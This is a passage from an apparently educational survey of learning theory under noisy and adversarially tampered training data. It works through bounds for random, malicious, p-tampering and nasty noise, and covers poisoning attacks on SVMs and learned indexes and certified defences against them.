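Here η_b is an upper limit on η that the learner must know, and it must be below 1/2. Setting it too high only increases the number of examples needed. For 1,000 hypotheses, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 5,900 examples at η_b = 0.2 and about 53,000 at η_b = 0.4. These figures are larger than necessary. Diochnos reports that Laird found a bound that grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

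A learner that isn't given an upper limit η_b on the noise rate η can estimate one. The true rule's disagreement rate is exactly η, and no hypothesis has a lower one, so the lowest rate in a large sample is an estimate of η. Angluin and Laird's procedure guesses η_b = 1/4, then 3/8, then 7/16, halving the distance to 1/2 each time. For each guess it draws a fresh sample, large enough to estimate every disagreement rate within a margin of half the remaining distance to 1/2. It accepts the guess if the lowest observed rate is below it by more than that margin.

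With 1,000 hypotheses, δ = 0.05 and a true η of 0.2, testing the guess of 1/4 takes about 360 examples. The procedure accepts this guess only if the lowest observed rate is below 0.125, which is unlikely, so it moves on to 3/8. Testing 3/8 takes about 1,530 more examples, and the procedure accepts it because the lowest observed rate is below 0.3125. The estimate takes relatively few examples, but it is well above the true rate. With η_b = 0.375, ERM needs about 33,900 examples, compared with 5,900 for a learner that knew the exact rate. Diochnos shows that when the procedure succeeds, 1 − 2η_b is at least a quarter of 1 − 2η, so not knowing the noise rate multiplies the main sample by at most 16.

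Real annotators find some inputs harder than others. Massart noise, a more general model, lets the label of each input x flip with its own probability η(x), which is at most η_b. A mistake at x then adds 1 − 2η(x) to the disagreement rate instead of a constant 1 − 2η. These amounts are all positive, so the true rule still has the lowest rate, but the order of the other hypotheses can change. Suppose that labels flip with probability 0.4 for inputs between 0.3 and 0.5 and never flip elsewhere. The disagreement rate is then 4 percentage points above the true threshold's for t = 0.3 and 10 points above it for t = 0.6, although t = 0.3 has twice the expected risk of t = 0.6.

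ERM fails when one class of labels is wrong more often than right. Suppose every true 0 keeps its label and every true 1 flips with probability 0.6. Most labels above the boundary are now 0. The threshold t = 0.5 disagrees with 30 per cent of all labels and t = 1 with only 20 per cent, so ERM chooses t = 1 and has an expected risk of one half. A learner that knew how the errors arose could still find the boundary, because the label 1 never occurs below it. Diochnos notes that theorists usually require only that the two flip rates add to less than one. Rates above one half can occur in practice when a biased earlier model supplies the labels.

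### Labels of the adversary's choice

Now let the adversary decide. In malicious classification noise it sees the true example when its turn comes and may return either label, and it may take everything that has happened so far into account. One might expect this freedom to cost the learner something. Robert Sloan proved that, for ERM with the true rule in a finite class, the sample bound for random flips still suffices:

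m ≥ 2ε⁻²(1 − 2η_b)⁻² ln(2|H|/δ).

The proof compares two samples with the same inputs and the same coin tosses. In the first, every label the adversary could change is flipped. With a sample of the stated size, the true rule makes fewer mistakes on this first sample than every bad hypothesis, with probability at least 1 − δ. The second is the adversary's actual sample, which differs only in that some of those labels keep their true values. Restoring a label to its true value removes one mistake from the true rule's count. A bad hypothesis that agrees with the true rule on that input also loses one mistake, and one that disagrees gains one. The true rule's lead therefore stays the same or grows by two with each restored label, so ERM still rejects every bad hypothesis.

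An adversary that wants ERM to fail can thus do no better than flip every label it can. Diochnos notes that the name is paradoxical, since malicious noise generally produces fewer wrong labels than random noise at the same rate. In the threshold example with η = 0.2, the adversary would like to mislabel everything between 0.5 and 0.7, but the coin lets it change only about a fifth of those examples, and the rest keep their true labels. In a large sample, correct labels therefore outnumber wrong ones in every such interval.

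The adversary's freedom does matter if H does not contain the true rule. Suppose the boundary is at 0.5 but the learner can only choose between t = 0.4, with an expected risk of 0.1, and t = 0.65, with 0.15. With η = 0.2, the adversary labels every open example between 0.5 and 0.65 as 0 and leaves the rest alone. The better threshold now disagrees with 13 per cent of the labels and the worse one with 12 per cent, so ERM with plenty of data picks the worse one. With random flips at the same rate, the better threshold would still have disagreed with fewer labels.

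If the lowest expected risk in the class is R*, the adversary can push ERM on a very large sample to a risk of at most R*/(1 − 2η). This is because a mistake by a competing hypothesis adds at least 1 − 2η to its disagreement rate on average, while a mistake by the best hypothesis adds at most 1. In this case the bound is about 0.17. When R* is zero, as Sloan's result assumes, the bound is also zero.

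The procedure for estimating η_b is also no longer safe. It relies on labels flipping at a steady rate, but an adversary can leave every label alone while the learner is measuring. The learner would then probably accept the first guess of 1/4 and train on about 8,500 examples. If the true rate were 0.4, Sloan's bound would require 53,000. Against such an adversary, the limit on tampering has to come from knowledge of the data's source, such as the share of labels that outside contractors supply.

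### Whole examples

In 1985 Valiant introduced a much harsher game, which he called malicious noise. Its adversary replaces the input as well as the label. An adversary that controls only labels can mislead the learner about a rare kind of input only as often as that kind turns up, but one that also chooses the input can use every turn to do so.

Kearns and Li used this power to show that no learner, with any amount of data, can guarantee an expected risk below ε if

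η ≥ ε/(1 + ε).

Diochnos gives a short proof, which needs only two rules in the class, c₁ and c₂, that agree on an input u and disagree on an input v. Let both rules assign 1 to u, and let c₁ assign 1 and c₂ assign 0 to v. Let D produce u with probability 1 − ε and v with probability ε. A hypothesis that is wrong about v then has an expected risk of at least ε, which is too high. The adversary uses every turn to submit v with the wrong label, and the learner receives the following mixture:

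| Example received | Probability if c₁ is true | Probability if c₂ is true |
|---|---|---|
| u with label 1 | (1 − η)(1 − ε) | (1 − η)(1 − ε) |
| v with label 1 | (1 − η)ε | η |
| v with label 0 | η | (1 − η)ε |

The two columns are identical when η = (1 − η)ε, which rearranges to η = ε/(1 + ε). The learner then receives the same distribution of examples whichever rule is true. If it finds a good hypothesis with probability 1 − δ when c₁ is true, it produces the same hypothesis with the same probability when c₂ is true, where that hypothesis is bad. An adversary with a higher η can recreate this mixture by submitting honest examples on its surplus turns.

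Theorists call this technique the method of induced distributions, after the distribution the adversary induces in the learner's sample. Unlike with the earlier lower bounds on sample size, more data do not help. At ε = 0.1, the limit on η is 1/11, or about 9.1 per cent. Of every eleven examples the learner then receives, on average nine are u and two are v, one with each label. At ε = 0.01 the limit is just under 1 per cent, so a learner can tolerate less tampering when it must be more accurate.

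The proof uses a distribution on two points, but the eleven thresholds of the running example have the same weakness when inputs are uniform. Suppose the true threshold is either 0.5 or 0.6. On each of its turns, the adversary submits a random input between the two with the wrong label. If η is 1/11, both labels are equally common in that interval and the learner cannot tell which threshold is true. Each candidate has an expected risk of at least 0.1 in at least one of the two cases, but a learner that could also choose t = 0.55 would have a risk of only 0.05 in both. The general proof rules out this compromise because every hypothesis must give the point v one label or the other. How much tampering a learner can tolerate in practice may therefore depend on the actual distribution, whereas the Kearns–Li limit covers the worst one.

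If the true rule is in a finite class, ERM can tolerate tampering rates arbitrarily close to the limit. The true rule disagrees only with tampered examples, so its disagreement rate is at most η. A bad hypothesis errs on at least a fraction ε of honest inputs, which make up 1 − η of the data, so its rate is at least (1 − η)ε whatever the adversary submits. In a large enough sample, the true rule therefore disagrees with fewer examples than any bad hypothesis whenever (1 − η)ε exceeds η, which is equivalent to η < ε/(1 + ε). Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient sample size of (2/γ²) ln(|H|/δ), where γ = (1 − η)ε − η. With 1,000 hypotheses, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 9,800 examples at η = 0.05 and about 138,000 at η = 0.08. This sample size grows without bound as η approaches 1/11.

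When the tampering rate η is known, the learner cannot guarantee a risk below η/(1 − η), which is about 1 per cent at η = 0.01. SpamBayes did far worse at that rate, passing fewer than one legitimate message in twenty under the strongest dictionary attack. The two results are compatible because this lower bound describes what an ideal learner with unlimited data could do. SpamBayes does not search for the rule with the fewest mistakes, and a class with a separate score for every word would need far more than 10,000 messages before the ERM guarantee applied.

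### Whole examples with correct labels

The Kearns–Li adversary depends on false labels, which would be prevented or caught in some settings, for instance if a trustworthy expert labels every input or the learner spot-checks the labels. Saeed Mahloujifar and Mohammad Mahmoody therefore studied p-tampering (p is the rate written here as η), in which the adversary may replace the whole example on its turns but must label the new input correctly. In *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2017) call the attack "defensible" because the adversary can always claim that its example came from the ordinary source.

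In the formal definition, the examples arrive one at a time. With probability η, the adversary sees the original example and everything the learner has received so far, then replaces the original with any example that D could have produced. Otherwise, the learner receives the original. The adversary might submit the same uninformative input repeatedly, or choose inputs that the learner's algorithm handles badly.

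PAC learning remains possible in the realisable case for any constant η below 1, under the usual condition that a large enough clean sample eliminates every bad hypothesis. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove this in a few lines in the shorter conference version of the paper. Since all labels are correct, the true rule makes no mistakes on the sample, so the learner can always find a hypothesis with zero empirical risk. About (1 − η)m of the examples are honest, independent draws from D. If these are enough to eliminate every bad hypothesis, they still do so when the adversary's examples are added, because correctly labelled examples can only eliminate more hypotheses.

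The cost to the learner is easy to calculate for a finite class. A bad hypothesis survives one round only if the adversary has its turn or the hypothesis gets an honest example right, so it survives with probability at most 1 − (1 − η)ε. The argument for clean data then gives

m ≥ ln(|H|/δ) / ((1 − η)ε).

With 1,000 hypotheses, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the learner needs about 100 examples if the data are clean, about 200 if the adversary replaces half of them, and about 990 if it replaces 90 per cent. In the threshold example, the adversary could submit the input 0.95 with its correct label 1 on every turn. The learner would learn nothing from these copies, but it would still locate the boundary from the remaining tenth of the sample.

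The following table compares the sample sizes from the bounds above, again for 1,000 hypotheses, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, with the true rule in the class and η known:

| What the adversary may change | η = 0.05 | η = 0.2 | η = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label, at random or by choice | 2,600 | 5,900 | 53,000 |
| The whole example | 9,800 | No sample suffices | No sample suffices |
| The whole example, with a correct label | 104 | 124 | 165 |

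The last row is so much lower than the first because only false labels can count against the true rule. They put the learner in the same position as in the agnostic case, even though a perfect rule exists.

An adversary limited to correct labels can still make failure more likely. For any deterministic learner that ends up with a risk of at least ε with probability δ on clean data, Mahloujifar and colleagues construct an attack that raises this probability to at least

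δ / (1 − η(1 − δ)).

The adversary works out how each possible next example would affect the chance of a bad hypothesis, and favours examples that raise it. If δ = 0.05, the probability of failure rises to at least 9.5 per cent when η = 0.5 and at least 34 per cent when η = 0.9. This is consistent with the positive result, because the learner can make δ very small with moderately more data, and the attack multiplies a small δ by only about 1/(1 − η). The same technique does more damage when the adversary targets a single test input.

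The guarantee depends on realisability, much as Sloan's does. The earlier learner, which can only choose between t = 0.4 and t = 0.65 when the boundary is at 0.5, shows why. The adversary submits the input 0.45 with its correct label, 0, on each of its turns. The better threshold, t = 0.4, gets this input wrong, so ERM chooses t = 0.65 once η exceeds about 5 per cent. Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open which non-realisable settings their results extend to.

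The definition requires only that the adversary's example could have come from D, so its label is guaranteed to be correct only if D never produces wrong labels. If D produces a wrong label with small probability α, the adversary can seek out those examples and raise their share to as much as α + η. The share rises much less, to at most (1 + η)α, if the adversary can only discard an example and let D produce another in its place. Mahloujifar and colleagues call this weaker attack p-resetting. It had already come up in research on Bitcoin, where a participant with a fraction p of the computing power has probability p of producing the next block of records and can discard the block if it dislikes the result.

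The positive result still holds if the adversary, instead of a coin, chooses which positions to tamper with, as long as it chooses before seeing the examples there. The result fails if the adversary can see the examples before choosing.

### When the data suffice but the computation does not

All these guarantees assume that the learner can find the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes. This is easy for thresholds, since the learner can sort the inputs and try each gap between them. Diochnos gives another easy case, the symmetric Boolean functions, which take strings of n zeros and ones and base the prediction only on the number of ones. For each number of ones, ERM predicts the majority label among the training examples with that many ones. With n = 20 there are about two million such functions, yet about 10,100 examples are enough for ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and η_b = 0.2, and the learner needs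 to go through them only once.

Another simple kind of rule, the monotone conjunction, has a list of features and predicts 1 exactly when every feature on the list equals 1. For example, a bank might approve a loan exactly when the applicant has a job, an address and no unpaid debts. With 100 features there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists, but the sample bound depends on the logarithm of that number, so it is only about 41,000 examples for the same ε, δ and η_b. But Angluin and Laird proved that finding the monotone conjunction with the fewest mistakes on an arbitrary sample is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method for it would also solve a large family of famous problems for which nobody has found such a method.

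Their proof translates one of those problems, vertex cover, into a training sample. A graph consists of points, some of them joined by lines, and a vertex cover is a set of points that touches every line. The task is to find the smallest one. The translation uses one feature per point and works as follows:

1. For each point, add an example with label 1 whose features are all 1 except for that point's feature, which is 0.
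2. For each line, add n + 1 identical examples with label 0 whose features are all 1 except for those of the line's two end points, which are 0.

A conjunction makes one mistake on the examples with label 1 for each feature it lists. It gets the examples for a line right only if it lists at least one of the line's end points. Missing a single line adds n + 1 mistakes, more than listing every point would. The conjunction with the fewest mistakes therefore lists the points of a smallest vertex cover. For three points in a row, with a line between each neighbouring pair, the sample has three examples with label 1 and eight with label 0. The best conjunction lists only the middle point and makes one mistake.

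No conjunction fits this sample perfectly. When one does, as with clean data in the realisable case, it is easy to find. The learner starts with a list of all features and strikes out every feature that is 0 in any example with label 1. This also works under p-tampering, where every label is still correct. More generally, Mahloujifar and colleagues show that a fast algorithm for finding a consistent hypothesis on clean data also gives fast learning against their adversary. This elimination method fails under label noise, because one example with a false label 1 can make the learner strike out a feature that belongs on the list.

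A class can be learnable even when ERM is hard for it. Diochnos describes how to repair the method for random flips, following an algorithm in a textbook by Kearns and Umesh Vazirani. The learner collects statistics for each feature, using all the examples in which that feature is 0. If the feature belongs to the true rule, the true labels of these examples are all 0, so a fraction η of them carry the label 1. If it does not belong and a fraction q of the true labels are 1, the fraction rises to η + (1 − 2η)q. With η = 0.2 and q = 0.2, the learner compares 20 per cent with 32 per cent, and a moderate sample is enough to tell them apart. It removes the features with clearly raised fractions. A feature that is almost never 0 has too few examples to judge, but keeping it hardly affects the risk.

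This simple test is unreliable when the adversary chooses the labels. The adversary could relabel true 1s as 0 whenever it gets the chance and leave the other labels alone. The fraction for the feature that does not belong would then fall from 32 to 16 per cent, while the adversary could hold the fraction for a feature that does belong at 20 per cent. Sloan's result shows that ERM needs the same amount of data for random and chosen labels, but it does not provide a fast substitute for ERM that works against both.

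The repaired method uses the sample only to estimate averages. Kearns generalised this idea into the statistical query model, in which the learner can ask only for approximate averages over the data. Algorithms that work this way resist several kinds of label noise. According to Diochnos, parity functions are the one notable class that has a fast learner on clean data but none in this model. A parity function picks some features and predicts 1 if an odd number of them equal 1. There are 2ⁿ such functions, as many as there are monotone conjunctions, so the same 41,000 examples would suffice for 100 features at η_b = 0.2. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm, ERM or otherwise, that learns parity functions from randomly flipped labels. Most researchers believe that none exists, and the security of several cryptographic systems depends on that assumption.

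## Tampering where the adversary picks the examples

The adversary now reads the whole training sample of m examples, chooses up to ηm of them, and changes those however it likes. After training, the learner still receives untampered inputs. When chance decided which labels the adversary could change, the learner needed only a larger sample to cope with a tampering rate of 20 per cent. An adversary that picks the labels itself can, at the same tampering rate, cause an error rate of 40 per cent, however large the sample.

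### A bound of 2η

Write R̂(h) for the empirical risk on the clean sample, which the learner never sees, and R̃(h) for the empirical risk on the tampered one. With the 0–1 loss, changing one example alters a hypothesis's number of mistakes by at most one. Changing ηm examples therefore moves its empirical risk by at most η in either direction:

|R̃(h) − R̂(h)| ≤ η for every h in H.

Let ĥ be the hypothesis that ERM would have chosen from the clean sample and h̃ the one it chooses from the tampered sample. Then

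R̂(h̃) ≤ R̃(h̃) + η ≤ R̃(ĥ) + η ≤ R̂(ĥ) + 2η.

The middle step holds because h̃ minimises R̃, and the other two apply the first inequality. The factor of 2 arises because falsely relabelling an example on which two hypotheses disagree removes a mistake from one and adds a mistake to the other.

The clean sample still consists of independent draws from D, because the adversary changes it only afterwards. The earlier argument from Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound therefore applies to it. With m ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2|H|/δ) examples, the learner has, with probability at least 1 − δ,

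R(h̃) ≤ R(h*) + 2η + ε,

where h* is again the best hypothesis in the class.

More data shrinks ε but does not change 2η. For 1,000 hypotheses, δ = 0.05 and η = 0.05, the bound on the excess risk is 0.2 with 2,120 examples and 0.11 with 212,000. The adversary's budget is a share of the sample, so it grows from 106 examples to 10,600. The learner does better if the adversary can change only a fixed number of examples. With 100 changes, 2η is 0.094 in the smaller sample and less than 0.001 in the larger one. The distinction between a fixed share and a fixed number matters a great deal for language models because their training sets are enormous.

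No other learner can guarantee less than 2η in general. Suppose two candidate rules disagree only about an input v, whose probability is just below 2η. The adversary relabels half of the examples of v. The learner then sees v with each label equally often, whichever rule is true, and a hypothesis that agrees with one rule on v has a risk of almost 2η if the other rule is true. Mahloujifar and colleagues credit Nader Bshouty, Nadav Eiron and Eyal Kushilevitz with matching upper and lower bounds for this kind of adversary, which sees all the original examples before it acts. The three called its tampering "nasty noise".

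The bound depends on the 0–1 loss. If losses range from a to b, the term becomes 2η(b − a). With log loss, or any other loss that has no upper limit, a single changed example can move the empirical risk by any amount, so the argument gives no guarantee.

### Two relabelled points

In the threshold example the learner has ten evenly spaced inputs, and with η = 0.2 the adversary may relabel two of them. The true threshold, t = 0.5, then makes two mistakes on the tampered sample whichever two the adversary picks. The result of ERM depends heavily on the choice:

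| Inputs relabelled as 0 | Threshold ERM chooses | Its mistakes on the tampered sample | Its expected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 and 0.65 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.65 and 0.75 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 0.75 and 0.85 | 0.5 or 0.9 | 2 | 0 or 0.4 |

The obvious attack, on the two points next to the boundary, is the least harmful of the three. To make t = 0.9 fit as well as t = 0.5, the adversary must relabel half of the four inputs between them. If it relabels the nearer half, t = 0.7 fits better than both 0.5 and 0.9. If it relabels the further half, 0.75 and 0.85, then thresholds 0.5 and 0.9 tie with two mistakes each, and every threshold between them makes at least three. If a coin flip opened each example to tampering with probability 0.2, the adversary could relabel both 0.75 and 0.85 in only one sample in 25 on average.

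The learner could break ties by choosing the lower threshold, which would avoid the error here. An adversary that knows this can relabel 0.15 and 0.25 as 1 instead. The tie is then between 0.1 and 0.5, the learner chooses 0.1, and its risk is 0.4, exactly 2η.

However, tampering that does more harm leaves more evidence. A learner that knows η can compute the right-hand side of the derivation's first step, R̂(h̃) ≤ R̃(h̃) + η. In the three rows of the table, this bound equals 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which is the expected risk of the wrong threshold each time. A learner that knows a perfect rule exists would be suspicious of the mistakes in the second and third rows, but the tampered sample in the first row looks clean.

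Diochnos gives a larger example of how badly ERM can fail when the adversary picks the labels. It again uses the symmetric Boolean functions, for which ERM groups the training examples by their number of ones and predicts the majority label in each group. The adversary selects a few groups with total probability just above the learner's target ε and relabels slightly more than half of the training examples in each. The majority label in those groups is now wrong, so every hypothesis that minimises the empirical risk errs on every input in them. Its risk is therefore at least ε, although the adversary has changed little more than a fraction ε/2 of the sample.

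With random strings of 100 digits, for instance, about 8.0 per cent have exactly fifty ones and 2.2 per cent have exactly forty-two. By relabelling just over half of the examples in these two groups, or about 5.1 per cent of the sample, the adversary gives ERM a risk of 10.2 per cent. If the adversary could have changed only a fifth of the labels, chosen at random, about 41,000 examples would have kept the risk below 10 per cent. When the adversary picks the examples, a large sample helps it, because each group's share of the sample settles close to its probability and the budget the adversary needs becomes predictable. By Diochnos's formula, an adversary with a budget of 6 per cent succeeds with probability at least 95 per cent once the sample has about 27,000 examples.

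### Replacing examples without false labels

These attacks all need false labels, so a trustworthy expert who labels every example would stop them. Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore also study an adversary that chooses which examples to replace but, as under p-tampering, must label the replacements correctly. It has a budget of ηm replacements. A weak budget adversary decides whether to replace the next example before seeing it, and a strong budget adversary decides after seeing it.

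The weak adversary gains little from picking which examples to tamper with. It leaves at least (1 − η)m examples alone, and these are still independent draws from D, because its decision can depend only on earlier examples, which carry no information about the next one. In the realisable case, the learner therefore does at least as well as it would on a clean sample of that size, much as it does under p-tampering.

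The strong adversary can hide part of the input space. For η = 0.1, the proof of Mahloujifar and colleagues uses twenty equally likely inputs and two possible rules. One rule assigns 0 to every input, and the other differs only by assigning 1 to input 20. Whenever input 20 turns up, the adversary replaces it with input 19 and its correct label, 0. Input 20 makes up about a twentieth of the sample, which is half the adversary's budget, so in a large sample the budget is almost always enough. The learner sees the same kind of sample under both rules and has to guess the label of input 20 without having seen it. A wrong guess gives a risk of 0.05. If the two rules are equally likely, the learner's expected risk is about 0.025, or η/4, however much data it collects.

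The threshold example behaves the same way. The adversary replaces 0.55 and 0.65 with two more copies of 0.95, correctly labelled 1. The thresholds 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 now all fit the sample perfectly, and ERM may end up with a risk of 0.2.

A hypothesis that makes no mistakes on the tampered sample is right about every clean example left in it, so it can err only on the clean examples the adversary removed, of which there are at most ηm. Its empirical risk on the clean sample is therefore at most η, half the limit for false labels. Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether their lower bound has a matching upper bound. This argument gives an upper bound of the same order for ERM with a finite class and enough data.

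### Adding examples without removing any

Many adversaries cannot remove examples, so they cannot hide an input. A spammer, for example, can send messages to a filter's owner but cannot delete anyone else's. *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty, 2026) studies an adversary that sees all m clean examples and then adds any number of others, each labelled by the true rule. The learner receives the clean and added examples together in random order. The additions look helpful because each one gives the learner correct information about the true rule.

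For ERM they are harmless because, as under p-tampering, correctly labelled examples can only eliminate more hypotheses. ERM's expected risk is at most of the order of

(d/m) ln(m/d),

where d is the VC dimension. This holds even if the adversary adds a million examples for each clean one, and no better guarantee is possible for ERM on clean data.

On clean data, more refined learners reach a risk of order d/m, without the logarithmic factor, which is about 7 when d = 10 and m = 10,000. Larsen and colleagues show that every learner known to reach this optimal rate can lose it when an adversary adds correctly labelled examples.

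One family of these learners trains ERM on several subsets of the sample and takes a majority vote. Voting helps because different subsets tend to lead to different mistakes, which the majority corrects. The adversary's additions can make the mistakes coincide. In the construction by Larsen and colleagues, the adversary finds d inputs missing from the clean sample, then adds copies of a special input that never occurs naturally. The correct label of this input is compatible with a hypothesis that errs on exactly those d inputs, and the ERM procedure picks that hypothesis whenever a subset contains the special input. If each subset contains a fixed share of the sample, as in the known optimal voters, a constant number of copies reaches most subsets, and the majority vote makes the same errors. The risk rises back to the order of (d/m) ln(m/d).

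That first proof relies on an ERM procedure designed to fail, but the result also holds when the procedure picks a hypothesis at random from those that fit, which is a much more natural choice. The damage is modest, since the voters have the same rate as plain ERM.

The other optimal method, the one-inclusion graph algorithm, can fail completely. To predict the label of a new input, it lists every way the class could label the training inputs and the new one together. It links any two labellings that differ at a single input, and directs the links so that at most d lead away from any labelling. If the training labels leave both labels possible for the new input, two linked labellings remain, and the algorithm uses the one the link points to. If each of the m + 1 inputs were treated in turn as the new one, the algorithm would make one mistake for each link leading away from the true labelling,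 so at most d in total. On clean data, each input is equally likely to be the new one, so the expected risk is at most d/(m + 1).

An adversary that sees the clean sample can break this symmetry. The new input always comes from D, but the adversary chooses the added examples and can place them so that the few mistakes fall on inputs from D. Larsen and colleagues show that, with as many added examples as clean ones, an adversary can force an expected risk of 1/4 in a class of VC dimension 1, and that this risk does not fall as m grows.

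The damage again depends on what the adversary sees before it acts. If it must choose its additions without seeing the clean sample, the clean examples are still independent draws once the additions are fixed, so the one-inclusion graph algorithm recovers its error guarantee of d/(m + 1). If the adversary sees the clean sample first, nobody knows whether any learner can always achieve error of order d/m. The bad cases in these proofs can still be learned, because a simple majority vote over all the hypotheses in the class makes no errors on them.

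Added examples with false labels do hurt ERM. If the adversary adds βm of them to m clean examples, the hypothesis with the lowest clean empirical risk makes at most βm extra mistakes. ERM's choice makes no more mistakes on the combined sample than that hypothesis does, so its clean empirical risk exceeds the lowest by at most β. If η is the adversary's share of the combined sample, β equals η/(1 − η), which is also the limit that Kearns and Li found for the case where chance decides which examples the adversary controls and it sets both the point and the label.

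The following limits apply to ERM in the realisable case with a finite class and ample data:

| What the adversary may do | Limit on ERM's expected risk | Limit at η = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel or replace examples after seeing them | 2η | 0.4 |
| Add examples with any label | η/(1 − η) | 0.25 |
| Replace examples after seeing them, with correct labels | η | 0.2 |
| Replace examples before seeing them, with correct labels | 0 | 0 |
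| Add examples with correct labels | 0 | 0 |

### Poisoning as a two-level problem

These limits cover the worst combination of class, distribution and sample. An adversary that faces one particular learner wants to know which changes do the most harm to it. Since the learner has committed itself to ERM, the adversary can work out what any tampered sample S′ would lead to. It solves

maximise R(h̃) over all S′ that differ from S in at most ηm examples,

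subject to h̃ minimising the empirical risk on S′ over H.

This is a bilevel (two-level) problem, because the constraint on the upper level is itself a minimisation. In the threshold example, exhaustive search solves it for false labels. There are 56 ways to relabel at most two of ten inputs, and each requires comparing eleven thresholds. With 10,000 examples and a budget of 100, the number of choices has more than 240 digits. Researchers have therefore settled for approximate solutions, usually with smooth losses, which let them calculate how a small change in one example shifts the trained model.

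An early study of this kind concerns the support vector machine (SVM), then among the most popular learning methods. An SVM computes a score f(x) and predicts the label +1 or −1 from the score's sign. It minimises the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), plus a penalty on large weights, so it is a form of regularised ERM. The loss is zero when the score has the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1, and it grows without limit as the score moves in the wrong direction.

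*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) considers an adversary that adds one training example with a fixed false label and can choose its position. The adversary cannot compute the expected risk, so it maximises the hinge loss on a separate validation set. The trained SVM changes smoothly with the added example's position as long as the same training examples define its boundary, so the adversary can improve the position in small steps. The validation loss has many local peaks, so this method may miss the highest one.

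They tested it on pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST (7 against 1, 9 against 8, and 4 against 0), with 100 training images, 500 validation images and about 2,000 test images per digit. In the runs they illustrate, adding a single image raised the test error from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent. A randomly chosen image with a false label did much less damage. The optimised images had come to look more like the digit they were labelled as. For example, the lower stroke of a 7 labelled as 1 had straightened.

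This is far more than the limit for added examples would suggest. With one example added to 100, β is 0.01, and a learner that minimised the 0–1 loss could make at most one extra mistake on the clean training images. The SVM lacks that protection for two reasons. Its loss has no upper limit, so one extreme example can outweigh many ordinary ones. Its linear rules also use 784 pixels, which gives the class a VC dimension of 785, far too large for 100 images to guarantee anything about the test error. Averaged over repeated runs, the error climbs steadily as the adversary adds more images, but the spread is large, which Biggio and colleagues attribute to the small samples.

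Their adversary also knows the training data and controls the label of whatever it adds. Biggio and colleagues call the first assumption generally unrealistic, though an adversary could substitute similar data of its own. They regard the assumption of control over labels as an important practical limitation, because the users of a spam filter decide what counts as spam. The adversary would also have to turn the numbers it has calculated into a real object, which can be done directly for images but can be hard for e-mail.

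Biggio and colleagues optimised one image at a time when adding several. A simpler problem shows how much such a step-by-step attack can miss. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (Sato, Aumüller and Matsui, 2026) studies database indexes that predict a record's position in a sorted list. The learner fits a straight line to keys and positions by least squares. The index then searches near the predicted position, so larger errors make it slower. The adversary inserts keys between the smallest and the largest, and each insertion moves every higher key up one place.

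Sato and colleagues prove that if any single insertion does damage, the most damaging one lies directly next to an existing key, so the adversary has at most two candidates per key to check. For the keys 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39, the best choice is 12. Repeating the procedure to choose a second key adds 10, but inserting 37 and 38 instead would have caused a larger error. Such gaps are usually small. In 3,000 test cases, a proven ceiling on the damage from any attack averaged 3 per cent above the damage from this step-by-step attack, and was never more than 25 per cent above it. These figures are for a straight line fitted to one input, and SVMs that take hundreds of pixels as input may behave differently.

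In this problem the adversary maximises the error on the poisoned data, since the inserted keys become part of the index. Maximising this error is different from maximising the clean risk. In the threshold example, relabelling 0.55 and 0.65 gives zero error on the tampered sample but a clean risk of 0.2. When the adversary can only add examples, however, the loss on the combined data can be used as an upper bound on the loss on the clean data, which makes it possible to prove that a defence works.

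### Removing outliers before training

One extreme example can dominate the hinge loss, so the learner can try to discard extreme examples before it trains. In 2017 Jacob Steinhardt, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang worked out how much damage an adversary can still do after this step. The learner fixes a region F of acceptable examples, removes everything outside it, and applies ERM to the rest. One version of F contains the examples within a certain distance of their class average. Another uses only the distance along the line that joins the two class averages.

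Suppose that the m clean examples all lie in F and that the adversary adds βm examples, which must also lie in F to survive. The learner minimises the sum of the losses on all of them. Since losses are never negative, the clean part of that sum is no larger than the whole, and ERM's choice h̃ makes the whole no larger than any other hypothesis h would. Dividing by m gives

R̂(h̃) ≤ R̂(h) + β × (the largest loss of h on any example in F).

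For any h, the right-hand side bounds the damage from every attack within the budget. The h that minimises it gives the best certificate. With the 0–1 loss, the largest loss is 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier limit of β. With the hinge loss, the region F keeps the largest loss finite. If some hypothesis has a clean loss of 0.05 and a loss of at most 2 anywhere in F, an adversary that adds 3 per cent more examples cannot raise the clean loss of ERM's choice above 0.11.

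Steinhardt and colleagues computed the best certificate with an online learning method that repeatedly finds the worst example in F for the current hypothesis and then adjusts the hypothesis. These examples form a candidate attack, and its damage often came close to the certified ceiling, which leaves little doubt about how vulnerable a data set is. The MNIST digits 1 and 7 and a collection of dog and fish photographs proved resilient even with a simple defence. A classifier that separates favourable from unfavourable film reviews on the website IMDB was more vulnerable, and adding 3 per cent of poisoned data raised its test error from 12 to 23 per cent. A likely reason is the number of features. The 25,000 training reviews contain almost 90,000 different words, so a region wide enough for ordinary reviews leaves the adversary a lot of room.

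The certificate's practical value depends on three assumptions. First, because it bounds the loss on the clean training data, it applies to future inputs only if the sample is large enough for the loss on them to be close to the training loss. Second, removing some genuine examples as outliers must make little difference to the trained model. Third, the adversary must be unable to change the region F. A learner that has only the tampered sample must estimate the class averages from it, so the added examples can shift the region meant to exclude them.

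Many filters in common use had no certificate, only a record of stopping earlier attacks. In 2018 Koh, Steinhardt and Liang tested several of them against an adversary that knew about the filter. The adversary's objective was the two-level problem with the added constraint that its examples pass the filter. The filters looked for examples that were far from their neighbours, had a high training loss, or did not fit the main directions of variation in the data. With 3 per cent of added data, the attacks raised the test error from 3 to 24 per cent on the Enron spam collection and from 12 to 29 per cent on the IMDB reviews. The same filters had stopped earlier attacks that were not designed to evade them. The IMDB error was also higher than the previous year's 23 per cent, which came from one particular attack and was not an upper bound.

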